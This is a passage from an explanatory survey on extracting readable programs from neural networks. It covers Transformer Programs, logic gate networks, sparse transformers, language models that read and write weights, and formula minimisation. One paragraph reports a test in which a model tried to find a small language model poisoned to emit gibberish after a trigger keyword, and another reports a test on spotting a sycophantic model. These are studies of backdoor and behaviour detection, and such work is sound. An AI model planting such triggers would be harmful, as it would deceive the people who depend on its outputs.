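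In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to fix this with three changes. As the temperature falls, they switch from softmax to a function that can give an option a weight of exactly zero. They also let heads use graded scores when the yes-or-no match is uncertain, and add position information to the counting heads. They report shorter programs on all eight tasks, and an improvement from 66.78% to 91.81% on the "double histogram" task, which asks how many distinct symbols occur as often as the current one. But Friedman and colleagues had already reported 98.40% on that task with the original method, so the improvement may come from a weak rerun of the baseline.

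### Whole answers and hardening

These scores count each output token separately. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, also counted how often the whole answer was right. The table gives the best network they found for each task before they changed the training data.

| Task | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Count each symbol | 100% | 100% |
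| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

An automatic solver found an error in one counting program despite its perfect score. Given seven copies of the number 4, the program answered six. The code showed that it had counted seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had needed a seven. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks, which then gave the right answer for all 335,922 possible inputs in the tested range.

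The program that ranks symbols by frequency was much harder to understand. It has over 2,000 lines and 96 attention and feed-forward components. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 it should answer 4, 3, 1, but it answers 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the mistake to the program's count of the 4s, which was correct but lowered the score of answer 3 by 8.584 and the score of answer 4 by only 1.445. They could explain individual errors this way, but they did not recover the full ranking algorithm. Part of the problem is that the last step of a Transformer Program chooses the answer by adding up real-valued weights, so it isn't discrete, and a reader can't tell why the weights have the values they do.

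Hardening a network's mixtures into discrete choices can reduce its accuracy. At one point in training, a network for addition got 90.50% of whole answers right using mixtures, but the program extracted at that point got only 14.16% right. Training for longer at lower temperatures helps the network adapt to discrete choices, but this run still ended at 56.12%. On the double histogram task, five networks each reached a best accuracy above 99.89%, but only one of the final programs was right on every test.

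### The Discrete Transformer

Transformer Programs mostly handle categories, so they need large tables to do arithmetic. *Weights to Code* keeps the separate slots but stores a single ordinary number in each. Its Discrete Transformer uses one kind of part to move numbers and another to calculate with them.

An attention head works as a pointer. It picks one variable as the query and one as the key. Single numbers are hard to compare flexibly, so the head first converts each into a vector by interpolating between learned vectors. It then scores every earlier position, adjusting for distance, and copies one number unchanged from the highest-scoring position. Small sub-networks do all the calculation, each reading two numbers and outputting one. The final answer is a weighted sum of all the variables. During training, the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1.

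To extract the program, the method first tests two hypotheses about each attention head against recorded attention patterns. The head may always attend a fixed number of positions back, or it may attend to the largest or smallest number within a window. A head that fits neither hypothesis may need a new kind, but in these experiments such heads had no effect on the output. For each sub-network, the method records inputs and outputs and runs symbolic regression on them. This search is far easier than it would be for a whole network because each sub-network has only two inputs. The method then starts from the output, drops variables with tiny weights, and replaces each remaining variable with its definition until only the original inputs are left.

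| Kind of task | Tasks | Accuracy of 1.00 | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic | 8 | 6 | Division by 3: 0.67; magnetic field: 0.02 |
| Nonlinear | 16 | 14 | Balanced parentheses: 0.98; binary addition: 0.99 |
| Continuous values | 5 | not applicable | Typical error from 0.0000004 to 0.009 |

MIPS reached 1.00 on 21 of the 24 integer tasks, one more than the Discrete Transformer, but it cannot handle continuous tasks. The benchmark excludes tasks whose rules the formula search cannot express.

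In all four imperfect cases, the error of the extracted program is close to the network's training error, so it seems the networks failed to learn the tasks and the extracted programs reproduced their errors. One likely reason is that a pointer retrieves only one number, so a task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

The successes need some care too. In tasks with a running result, the network sees the ten inputs followed by its own earlier answers. The program for a running total is

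```
V1 = value 9 positions back
output = V0 + V1
```

where `V0` is the latest answer. The next input is nine positions back only if the list has exactly ten numbers, so the program would be wrong for a list of twenty. Access to earlier answers also makes the tasks easier than they sound. Running parity becomes the XOR of two numbers, the latest answer and the next bit.

A program can also be correct and still hide what it computes. This is the one for a running sum modulo 3, condensed, where `last` is the latest answer and `new` is the next input:

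```
s = last + new
m = 1.25/(s + 0.59) + 1.05/(s - 2.53) - 1.69
output = -0.53*m + 0.16*last + 0.15*new
```

The output correctly rounds to 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1 for sums of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, but for a sum of 5 it rounds to 1 instead of 2. The formula search had no remainder operation, so it found a curve that passes close to the right values. A reader would not guess from the code that the task was about remainders.

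Removing parts of the network changes the algorithm it learns. To output the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally uses a sub-network to compute

$$x_{t-1} + \text{ReLU}(x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

When the researchers removed all the sub-networks, an attention head learned to copy the larger number directly. In another task, which simulates a spring, the usual program is $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$. With the two latest answers hidden, the network learned $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$ instead. Applying the first formula to $y_{t-1}$ and substituting the result gives the second, so both are right.

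### Circuits of logic gates

A network can also be built without weights. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) trained networks made only of logic gates such as AND and XOR. A gate with two binary inputs has four possible input pairs and can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are $2^4 = 16$ different gates.

During training, every gate is a mixture of all 16 possible gates. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) describes the mixture as a softmax over 16 trainable numbers. The values passed between gates can be anything from 0 to 1, so each operation needs a continuous version. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) explains that AND becomes the product $ab$, which gives the usual answers when $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1. After training, each position in the network keeps its most probable gate.

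Hardening can change the result here too. Suppose a gate is 55% AND and 45% OR, and its inputs are 1 and 0. The mixture outputs 0.45, while the hardened gate is AND and outputs 0. A later gate that relied on the 0.45 now gets the wrong value. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) lists such discretisation errors among the main obstacles to larger networks, along with the computation needed for training and weak training signals in deep networks. Even with careful starting values, adding layers reduced accuracy. The paper traces these problems to the 16 numbers per gate and proposes a version that needs a quarter as many. This version trains in 8.5 times fewer steps, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, stays stable or improves.

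The finished circuit is a program in which every step is an exact logical operation. Petersen and colleagues designed these circuits for speed, and report classifying over a million images of handwritten digits per second on one processor core. Their training does nothing to favour circuits that a person could follow. In the original design, the wiring is random and fixed, so a gate might compute the AND of two unrelated pixels. According to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), later versions also learn the wiring and the cut-offs that turn continuous inputs into bits. Training can then connect related inputs, but a large circuit can still be unreadable even if each gate is meaningful.

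### Networks with mostly zero weights

A less drastic restriction is to keep an ordinary transformer but force most of its weights to be zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, down to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

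They then tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when each part of the model outside the circuit was replaced with its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary ("dense") model that predicted text equally well. Deleting the circuit and keeping everything else severely damaged performance on the task.

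The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active on both kinds of opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing quote. In RASP this would be one `select` and one `aggregate`.

People produced this description, spending roughly a day on each of three circuits they had chosen because they looked simple. The components of the quote circuit have 41 connections in total, including the nine in the circuit. A circuit that counts nested brackets is less isolated. Its six channels have 283 connections, and other components left out of the explanation have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance. In more complex tasks,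 concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, unlike in dense models.

### Formulas from a graph network

A very small restriction can be enough if it is in the right place. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) uses graph networks, which suit systems of interacting objects such as planets. For each pair of objects, one small network computes a message, which is a list of numbers. A second small network takes the sum of the messages each object receives and predicts how that object will move.

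If the messages can be long, the first network may spread the relevant information over many numbers. Limiting each message to as many numbers as there are dimensions of space leaves room for little except the force between the two objects. The first network can still rotate or stretch the force, because the second network can undo this after the addition. Symbolic regression on the messages can then recover the force law as a formula. The method depends on researchers already knowing that forces act between pairs and add up. For a task such as translating a sentence, nobody knows what the equivalent of a force would be.

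### How much capability each approach gives up

These approaches have different drawbacks. A narrow message channel does little harm if the data follow the assumed structure. Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer lose accuracy on tasks that a standard network of similar size can learn, and the loss grows as inputs get longer or as a task needs information from more positions. The main difficulty with logic gate networks is training deep ones.

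Weight-sparse transformers lose less flexibility but need more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as for dense models of the same ability. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its readability, but they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, but hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

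### Does a readable network explain an ordinary one?

Even if readable networks can't replace ordinary ones, they may still help us learn how ordinary networks work. This requires the two to use similar algorithms, which the restrictions on readable networks can prevent. For example, the ordinary transformer that Huang and colleagues decompiled into a five-line program sorts by looking for the next larger number in the list. A head in a Transformer Program matches each query value with exactly one key value, so it can't easily express "larger than". The Transformer Program that Friedman and colleagues examined used a collection of rules of thumb instead, so it would have been a misleading model of how the ordinary transformer sorts.

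The bracket-counting circuit is better evidence that findings from a sparse model can carry over to dense ones. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough to call for two closing brackets. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that they also use an average, although other mechanisms could also get worse on long lists.

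A more direct approach is to train a sparse model to imitate a dense one. Gao and colleagues connected the two with "bridges", simple maps that translate the activations of one model into those of the other before each attention and feed-forward layer. They trained the sparse model so that computation could switch between the two models partway through and still produce the dense model's output. Then they gave the dense model a string that began with a double quote, and changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to its value for a single quote. After they translated this change back into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These tests show that the dense model's activations contain the quote type in a form that the bridge can find and change,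 but the dense model could compute it with a very different circuit.

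## Can a language model read weights and write the program?

The methods described so far are hand-designed, each for a particular kind of network. Another possibility is to train one network, called a meta-model, to interpret another from its weights. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) notes that a network's weights and architecture fully determine what it does on every input, and asks why researchers don't simply learn a function from weights to an interpretation. According to Atkinson, much of the work on meta-models has tried to recover a network's training settings and test performance, which reveal much less than a program would.

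To learn decompilation, a meta-model needs many examples of weights paired with the program they implement. Trained networks don't come with a program, but Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, can produce as many pairs as needed. A researcher can generate thousands of RASP programs, compile them, train the meta-model to map the weights back to the code, and test it on programs it has not seen.

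A high score on that test would be weak evidence that the meta-model could read trained networks. Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream and builds the same operation in much the same way every time, so a meta-model could succeed by learning these regularities, which training doesn't produce. A trained network that ran exactly the same program could have its variables mixed together, like the recurrent networks that MIPS had to clean up, and its weights would look quite different. Mixing the compiled networks' variables in the same way before training the meta-model would help, but only with trained networks that contain a short RASP program.

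*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Weight Oracles, language models fine-tuned to read raw weights. They predicted the outputs of small transformers with up to 99% accuracy on held-out cases, while ordinary code carried out the operations that involve no weights. But a model can predict a network's output without producing a readable program.

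### Weights written by a language model

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reporting that GPT-6 Astra, a general language model, could read, repair and write the weights of other networks without fine-tuning for the task. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), the post describes eight experiments on networks ranging from about 17,000 weights to language models. In some experiments Astra had no tools, and in others it had Python and could run the network a limited number of times.

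The Breakout network described earlier comes from this line of work. Astra wrote it in a single reply in the MIT experiment, and it scored 517. A network of the same architecture scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning. That baseline is probably weak, because other researchers have reached about 679 with a tuned version of the same training method. They may have counted scores differently, though.

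Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, began repeating the experiments the day after the post appeared. Their report is a preliminary working note from a three-day sprint. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, two of the models under test, wrote most of the code, and nobody has reviewed it independently. Most results come from one to five runs. The main result held up, with scores of 514, 550 and 307 for three new Breakout networks.

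To test whether Astra had remembered a Breakout network from its training data, the team asked it for networks for two versions of the game that exist nowhere else, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. Astra's new networks averaged 515 on both. A network it had written for the normal game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these versions, so Astra must have adapted the weights to the new rules.

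The team also asked each model to write its strategy as a Python program. The table gives the average Breakout scores.

| Model | Released | Score as Python | Score as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 78.7 | 31.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626.1 | 112.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 695.7 | 456.9 |

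Opus 5.5's score of 112.0 counts two runs as zero because the model ran out of output tokens before writing any weights. The one network it finished scored 336. Claude Opus 5 could already write an excellent program in July but couldn't turn one into weights. Goworek and colleagues conclude that the new ability is compilation, in which the model designs a program and then translates it into weights. Andreas Maier, one of several people who published criticisms within days of the MIT post, described the writing experiments in the same way.

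### From weights back to Python

If the written networks are compiled programs, it should be possible to decompile them. The Turing team gave Astra's Breakout network to Opus 5.5 and to Astra, working separately. Each model received the weights, the architecture, and the game's rules and source code. The team let them analyse the weights with Python but told them not to run the network or any of its layers, or simulate the game. Nothing enforced these instructions, but another agent later checked that neither model had broken them.

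Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs, as mentioned at the start, matched the network in every game state tested. Over 1,000 games they also averaged 502.9 points, exactly as the network did. The two models also agreed on how the network works. Two neurons track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer then moves the paddle towards that column. In outline, the strategy is

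```
target = column where the ball will land
if paddle is left of target:   move right
if paddle is right of target:  move left
```

Neither model found any connection to the bricks, which the network ignores.

Both models had the game's source code, but two further tests make it unlikely that they simply wrote a good strategy without looking closely at the weights. First, the models also decompiled networks by weaker models, including two that scored only 14 and 1, and their programs reproduced the bad moves. Second, when the team told them nothing about the game, their programs still matched Astra's network on every board. Both worked out that the inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid, and Opus 5.5 also identified the ball, its trail and the paddle.

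This was so easy because only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 neurons in the first layer do anything. The table compares the two written networks with one trained by reinforcement learning.

| Breakout network | Share of weights in use | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained | nearly all | 0.08 | below 9 |

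Large weights make a neuron behave like a switch. The sigmoid AND neuron from the beginning only gave outputs between 0.18 and 0.62. Multiplying its weights and bias by 200 makes the outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1 to more than 40 decimal places, so a reader can replace the neuron with AND without losing anything. With a factor of 3, the outputs are about 0.01, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.82, so rounding them could still introduce errors.

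A trained network has this problem at nearly every neuron, and each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions that a reader can't safely drop. Goworek and colleagues ran the decompilation test only on networks that language models had written, so the perfect match shows that a language model can recover a program that another language model wrote into the weights. It is still an open question whether it could do the same for a trained Breakout network.

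### Longer searches and tasks without a known program

A language model can write much more exact networks if it can see how they score and try again. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote code that set every weight of a small transformer, with no training allowed. After each attempt, the agent saw the network's accuracy on 200 examples and revised the code, usually for 30 to 50 rounds. With Opus 5.5 as the agent, each of the 26 runs on 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, ended with a network that was right on all 2,000 new examples.

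Most of these networks carry out a textbook algorithm. For the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the network replaces the pair $(A, B)$ with $(|A-B|, \min(A,B))$ until one of them is zero:

$$(48,18) \to (30,18) \to (12,18) \to (6,12) \to (6,6) \to (0,6) \to (6,0)$$

Three ReLU neurons are enough for one step, which the network repeats 1,000 times. The test used numbers of up to three digits, and the slowest pair, 999 and 1, takes all 1,000 steps. For 2,000 and 1, the network would stop long before reaching the answer. Mehta and colleagues warn that a perfect test score doesn't guarantee correct outputs on all inputs.

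As a test of whether the networks were understandable, Opus 5.5 described each one in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from only the description and the task. The rebuilt networks were right on every hidden example in the algorithmic tasks. Since these tasks have well-known solutions, the size of the rebuilt networks is more informative than their accuracy. They had on average 1.74 times as many weights as the originals, while networks rebuilt without the description had about 2,000 times as many, so the short description conveys the network's design.

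The agent did less well on language, where it had no algorithm to copy. Its best network for judging whether a film review is positive looks for 1,515 hand-written word patterns and counts positive evidence as negative when it follows a word such as "not". On three of four language tasks, the networks clearly beat a baseline of always giving the most common answer. They did worse than this baseline on the fourth task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

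In a similar case, Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network for recognizing handwritten digits in one reply, without tools or access to any images. They compared Astra's network with a trained network of the same architecture and with a template classifier, which averages the training images of each digit and picks the digit whose average is closest to the new image.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
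|---|---|
| Written by Astra (average of three) | 49.6% |
| Template classifier | 82.0% |
| Trained network | 96.7% |

Astra's first layer detects strokes, loops and ink in certain regions, and its second layer matches these against several imagined versions of each digit. The networks recognised at least 74% of the 0s and 1s but at most 23% of the 9s. Guessing would give about 10%, so Astra's general knowledge of what digits look like helped. The comparison with the template classifier is a little unfair to Astra, because the template classifier had seen the 60,000 training images. But the result shows that much of what a digit classifier uses comes from data that nobody has described in words.

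### Naming the game a trained network plays

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to name the game that a trained network played, giving it no tools and only a list of the network's weights and a description of the inputs. In the Turing team's repeat of this test, Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 runs, three on each of four games.

The control shuffled the weights within each matrix, keeping the same numbers but changing their positions. Both models then performed at chance, so they had been using the weights. The control matters because a model can answer confidently without using the weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a weaker model, answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a typical confidence of 80%.

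The models mostly read the first layer. Its inputs are the squares of a 10 × 10 board, with a separate copy of the board for each kind of object, such as the player or the obstacles. The prompt includes a label for each copy. Training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. If an object never appears on some square, that input is always 0, and its weights keep their small starting values. The sizes of the weights therefore show where objects appeared during training.

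Sean Goedecke, another critic, showed that a few lines of code turn these weights into a picture. Breakout's paddle appears as a bright row at the bottom, and the corridors of Pac-Man's maze are easy to recognise. A person needs no special skill to name the game from such a picture, though Astra identified the game from the list of numbers alone.

To find out whether Astra could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment:

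- In the first, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and has to dodge its bullets.
- The second is Whac-A-Mole, where the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action.
- In the third, the player is stuck on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots at targets above and below.

Astra recovered the layout every time. It found the nine holes of Whac-A-Mole and named the game in all three runs. With an earlier network, trained for less time, that used only six of the holes, it found those six. But it mostly missed the rules. It described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. For the asteroid game, it never identified the spaceship as the source of the bullets, and all three of its answers named the game as "Frogger".

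Astra went further in one of its nine answers, on the third game. The player never leaves the middle row, yet "up" and "down" have strong and distinct weights. Astra inferred that these actions must do something other than move, and suggested shooting, with 64% confidence. Decompilation needs this kind of inference, but in the other two runs on the same network, Astra interpreted the targets as objects to catch.

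### Image networks and the order of the labels

Ahmed found a similar pattern in image networks. He trained convolutional networks of about 125,000 weights and gave Opus 5.5 all the weights as text, with no tools or output labels. The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In the usual class order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals.

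Opus 5.5 named the data set with about 90% confidence. It also found a real pattern in the last layer, where the weights separate the four vehicle outputs from the six animal outputs. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, without changing how the network recognises them. Opus 5.5 again found the right group of four, but it named the classes by their usual positions. It called output 2, now the aeroplane, a bird, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong.

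After he shuffled the weights, the network did no better than chance, but Opus 5.5 still gave CIFAR-10 as its best guess, with 45% confidence. The image size and number of outputs are apparently enough to suggest it. Opus 5.5 also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. It named one output "frog", though a feature that favours that output responds most to trees.

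The model did short calculations well. From one network's stored averages, it correctly worked out that training had stopped after about three updates. Ahmed found no sign that it traced the computation through the middle layers, and that computation is what an extracted program has to describe. He tested one model, mostly with single runs, and says his results don't refute the MIT report, which used Astra.

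### Reading and editing language models

The results are weaker for language models. According to Ahmed, the MIT team found that Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter the user), but could when it also saw their attention patterns. Matthew Honnibal objected that "natively" reading weights covers very different set-ups, since every language-model experiment in the post used Python and only three of the eight experiments used raw weights alone.

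In a stricter test by Goworek and colleagues, Astra had to pick out a small language model that they had poisoned to write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra succeeded in all 10 runs when the poison was present throughout training. When the poison was added in extra training afterwards, Astra succeeded in only 7 of 10 runs, which could be luck. It never found the keyword or described the malicious behaviour.

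The most widely reported claim was that Astra raised the score of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. Curtis Pyke pointed out that the edit mainly stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly, and that the gain shrinks sharply with other text-generation settings. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading, fixing and writing weights, concludes that language models still lack the precision to repair a specific fault in a large language model without damaging the rest.

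Astra seems better at applying known research methods than at reading weight values directly. In one of the MIT experiments, it found the attention heads that copy earlier text by multiplying weight matrices together, which is also how Huang and colleagues get the `select` lines of their programs. The method comes from earlier work by Elhage and others, which the prompt had not mentioned. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, described the whole result as Astra being surprisingly good at old-school mechanistic interpretability. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, quoted in the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, thinks Astra probably has this ability only because its training included earlier experiments in which people had done the same thing.

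## How are extracted programs simplified?

The first version of an extracted program is usually longer than it needs to be, whatever method produced it. For the task Bitwise_And, where each output bit should be 1 when both input bits are 1, MIPS produced a correct program with two state variables. The formula that updates one of them is an OR of six ANDs with four conditions each, where a programmer would have written `c and d`.

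Some of the extra length comes from the extraction method. MIPS starts with one AND for every row of a lookup table where the output is 1, even if several rows follow the same rule. Decision trees cause a different problem, which González (2017) describes in *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*. González trained deep networks on 20 known logical functions, then tried to recover the functions by fitting small trees to one layer at a time. A tree asks its questions in order, so each path through it records the earlier answers whether or not they matter. One example tree yields this rule:

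```
a <= 2  OR  (a > 2 AND b > 3)
```

The condition `a > 2` is redundant because the rule is already true when `a` is 2 or less. Replacing conditions in one layer with the rules from the previous layer adds more unnecessary conditions, which can include impossible combinations such as `x > 0.3 AND x <= 0.2`.

The network can also be redundant. In the Discrete Transformer's program for adding the last two numbers, two attention heads fetch the same number. *Weights to Code* reports that a mild penalty on the output weights during training greatly reduces this duplication.

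### Exact simplification and pruning

Deleting `a > 2` from the rule above is exact, because the shorter rule gives the same answer on every input. Pruning only has to preserve or improve a score on the tested inputs. For example, one of the changes that González considers merges these two rules into a third:

```
rule 1:  a <= 0.3 AND b > 4 AND c > 2
rule 2:  a <= 0.2 AND b > 3 AND d > 2
merged:  a <= 0.3 AND b > 3
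```

If `a` is 0.1, `b` is 5, and `c` and `d` are both 0, neither original rule is true, but the merged rule is. The method goes through the rules, starting with the least precise. For each rule, it tries deleting it, removing one of its conditions, or merging it with another rule. It makes the best of these changes only if accuracy goes up.

Pruning often made the extracted formulas more accurate as well as shorter, because the small trees contained errors. In 293 comparisons that used every possible input, pruning raised accuracy 123 times and lowered it 7 times. When the extraction used only part of the data, accuracy on the remaining inputs rose in 146 of 691 comparisons and fell in 52. The causal pruning that Huang and colleagues apply to transformers is also allowed to change the program's answers, as long as match accuracy stays high enough.

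A pruned program therefore needs a new faithfulness test. An exactly simplified program doesn't, provided that the simplifier is correct.

### Minimising a logical formula

The classic exact method for simplifying DNF formulas is the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which Willard Quine and Edward McCluskey developed in the 1950s. The MIPS program for the dot product of two lists of bits modulo 2 outputs, at each step, whether both lists have had a 1 in the same position an odd number of times so far. If `a` is the previous answer and `b` and `c` are the current bits, the update that Michaud and colleagues print is an OR of four ANDs. Each AND has three conditions and describes one row of the truth table where the new answer is 1. The first is `not a and b and c`.

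The algorithm finds pairs of rows in the truth table that have output 1 and differ in only one input. That input doesn't matter for those two rows, so one shorter AND can replace both. For example, the rows 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1 merge into `a and not b`. The algorithm repeats this until nothing more merges. The remaining ANDs are called prime implicants. Removing any condition from one of them would make it true for a row with output 0.

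| Row with output 1 (a, b, c) | Prime implicants that cover it |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | `not a and b and c` |
| 1, 0, 0 | `a and not b`, `a and not c` |
| 1, 0, 1 | `a and not b` |
| 1, 1, 0 | `a and not c` |

The last step is to choose the smallest set of prime implicants that covers every row. Here we need all three, because each is the only one that covers some row:

```
(not a and b and c) or (a and not b) or (a and not c)
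```

This has seven conditions instead of twelve. In other cases, there is more than one way to simplify. For one function, Lehmann and colleagues found two equally short programs, which differ because either of two prime implicants can cover the same row.

No OR of ANDs for the dot product is shorter, but there is a much better way to write it:

```
a XOR (b AND c)
```

This flips the previous answer whenever both bits are 1. A minimiser that allows only ORs of ANDs can't produce it. MIPS also tries counting how many inputs are 1, but that doesn't help here because `a` has a different role from `b` and `c`.

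We could instead use a minimiser that writes every function as an XOR of ANDs. This would give the dot product in its short form, but an OR of 20 inputs would need 1,048,575 terms. In DNF, an OR is short but an XOR is long, and parity is the worst case. Changing any single bit changes the parity, so no two rows with output 1 can be merged. A DNF for the parity of eight bits needs all 128 ANDs, and several of González's extractions of this function ran past a 24-hour limit.

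Finding the shortest DNF is hard in general. A function of $n$ inputs has $2^n$ rows in its truth table and can have even more prime implicants, roughly $3^n/n$ in bad cases. Choosing the smallest set of these that covers the function is NP-complete even with the whole table available. The problem is harder still if the input is a formula instead of a table. Christopher Umans proved in 1998 that this version is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, which roughly means that it would probably stay hard even with an instant way to check whether two formulas are equivalent.

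None of this matters for MIPS, whose logical formulas here have three or four inputs. For larger formulas, engineers use heuristics such as Espresso, a chip-design program from the 1980s. Espresso removes conditions from each AND as long as the AND stays correct, deletes ANDs that the others already cover, then adds some conditions back and repeats the process. The result is always equivalent to the original formula but may not be the shortest.

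### Values that don't matter

Minimising one formula at a time can miss most of the possible savings. In the Bitwise_And program, `a` and `b` are the state variables, and `c` and `d` are the current input bits. The six ANDs in the formula for `next_a` stand for the six rows of its truth table where the new value is 1:

| a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
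| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two more lines complete the core of the program:

```
next_b = c+d==0 or c+d==2
output = next_a+next_b>1
```

The Quine–McCluskey algorithm shortens the formula for `next_a` to

```
(c and d) or (not a and b and c) or (not a and b and d)
```

This is the shortest DNF, but it still depends on the previous values of `a` and `b`, even though the task requires no memory. We can see why from the other two lines, where the output is 1 only if both new variables are 1, and `next_b` is 1 only if `c` and `d` are equal.

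| c | d | next_b | next_a | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | depends on a and b | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | depends on a and b | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When `c` and `d` differ, the output is 0 whatever `next_a` is. `next_a` doesn't affect the next step either, because the shortened formula uses the old `a` only in `not a and b`, which is false whenever `b` is 0. Engineers call such table entries "don't-cares", and a minimiser may fill them in with whatever values give the shortest formula.

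Half of the 16 rows in the table for `next_a` are don't-cares. In the other half, `next_a` equals `c`, so the six ANDs simplify to `c`. The output is then `c and (c == d)`, which is the same as `c and d`. Neither state variable affects the output any more, so we can delete both.

The simplified program gives the right answer for every input, but it leaves out some information about the network. When the two bits differ, the original program sets `a` to 1 if the previous pair was 0, 0 or if this is the first pair, and to 0 otherwise. MIPS gets its variables from clusters of hidden states, so the network's hidden state presumably contains some information about the previous pair that doesn't affect its output. The longer version is therefore worth keeping for anyone studying what the network stores rather than only what it computes.

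Don't-cares can also come from inputs that never occur. The exact rules for Claude Opus 5.5's Breakout network treat all boards that can't occur in a game as don't-cares, which the game's code justifies. It would be much riskier to treat every input missing from a test set as a don't-care, because the simplified program could do anything on those inputs. The minimiser would still be exact on the inputs it was given, but the result would be no safer than a pruned program.

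Other programs get simpler only when we change what a variable stores. The MIPS program for a running total starts `a` at 884, subtracts each input from it, and outputs `884 - a`. Each line is already short, but if we replace `a` with `total`, defined as `884 - a`, the program starts `total` at 0, adds each input to it, and outputs it. The normalisers that MIPS applies to the weights before extraction make similar changes, but here they did not remove the offset of 884.

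### Decision diagrams

Some functions are better written as binary decision diagrams than as formulas. A binary decision diagram tests one input at a time, in a fixed order, and follows a different arrow for each value until it reaches a final 0 or 1. Unlike in a decision tree, paths can rejoin whenever the rest of the calculation is the same. The diagram for the parity of 20 bits has 39 tests, compared with 524,288 ANDs in DNF. The majority vote over 21 inputs takes 121 tests instead of 352,716 ANDs.

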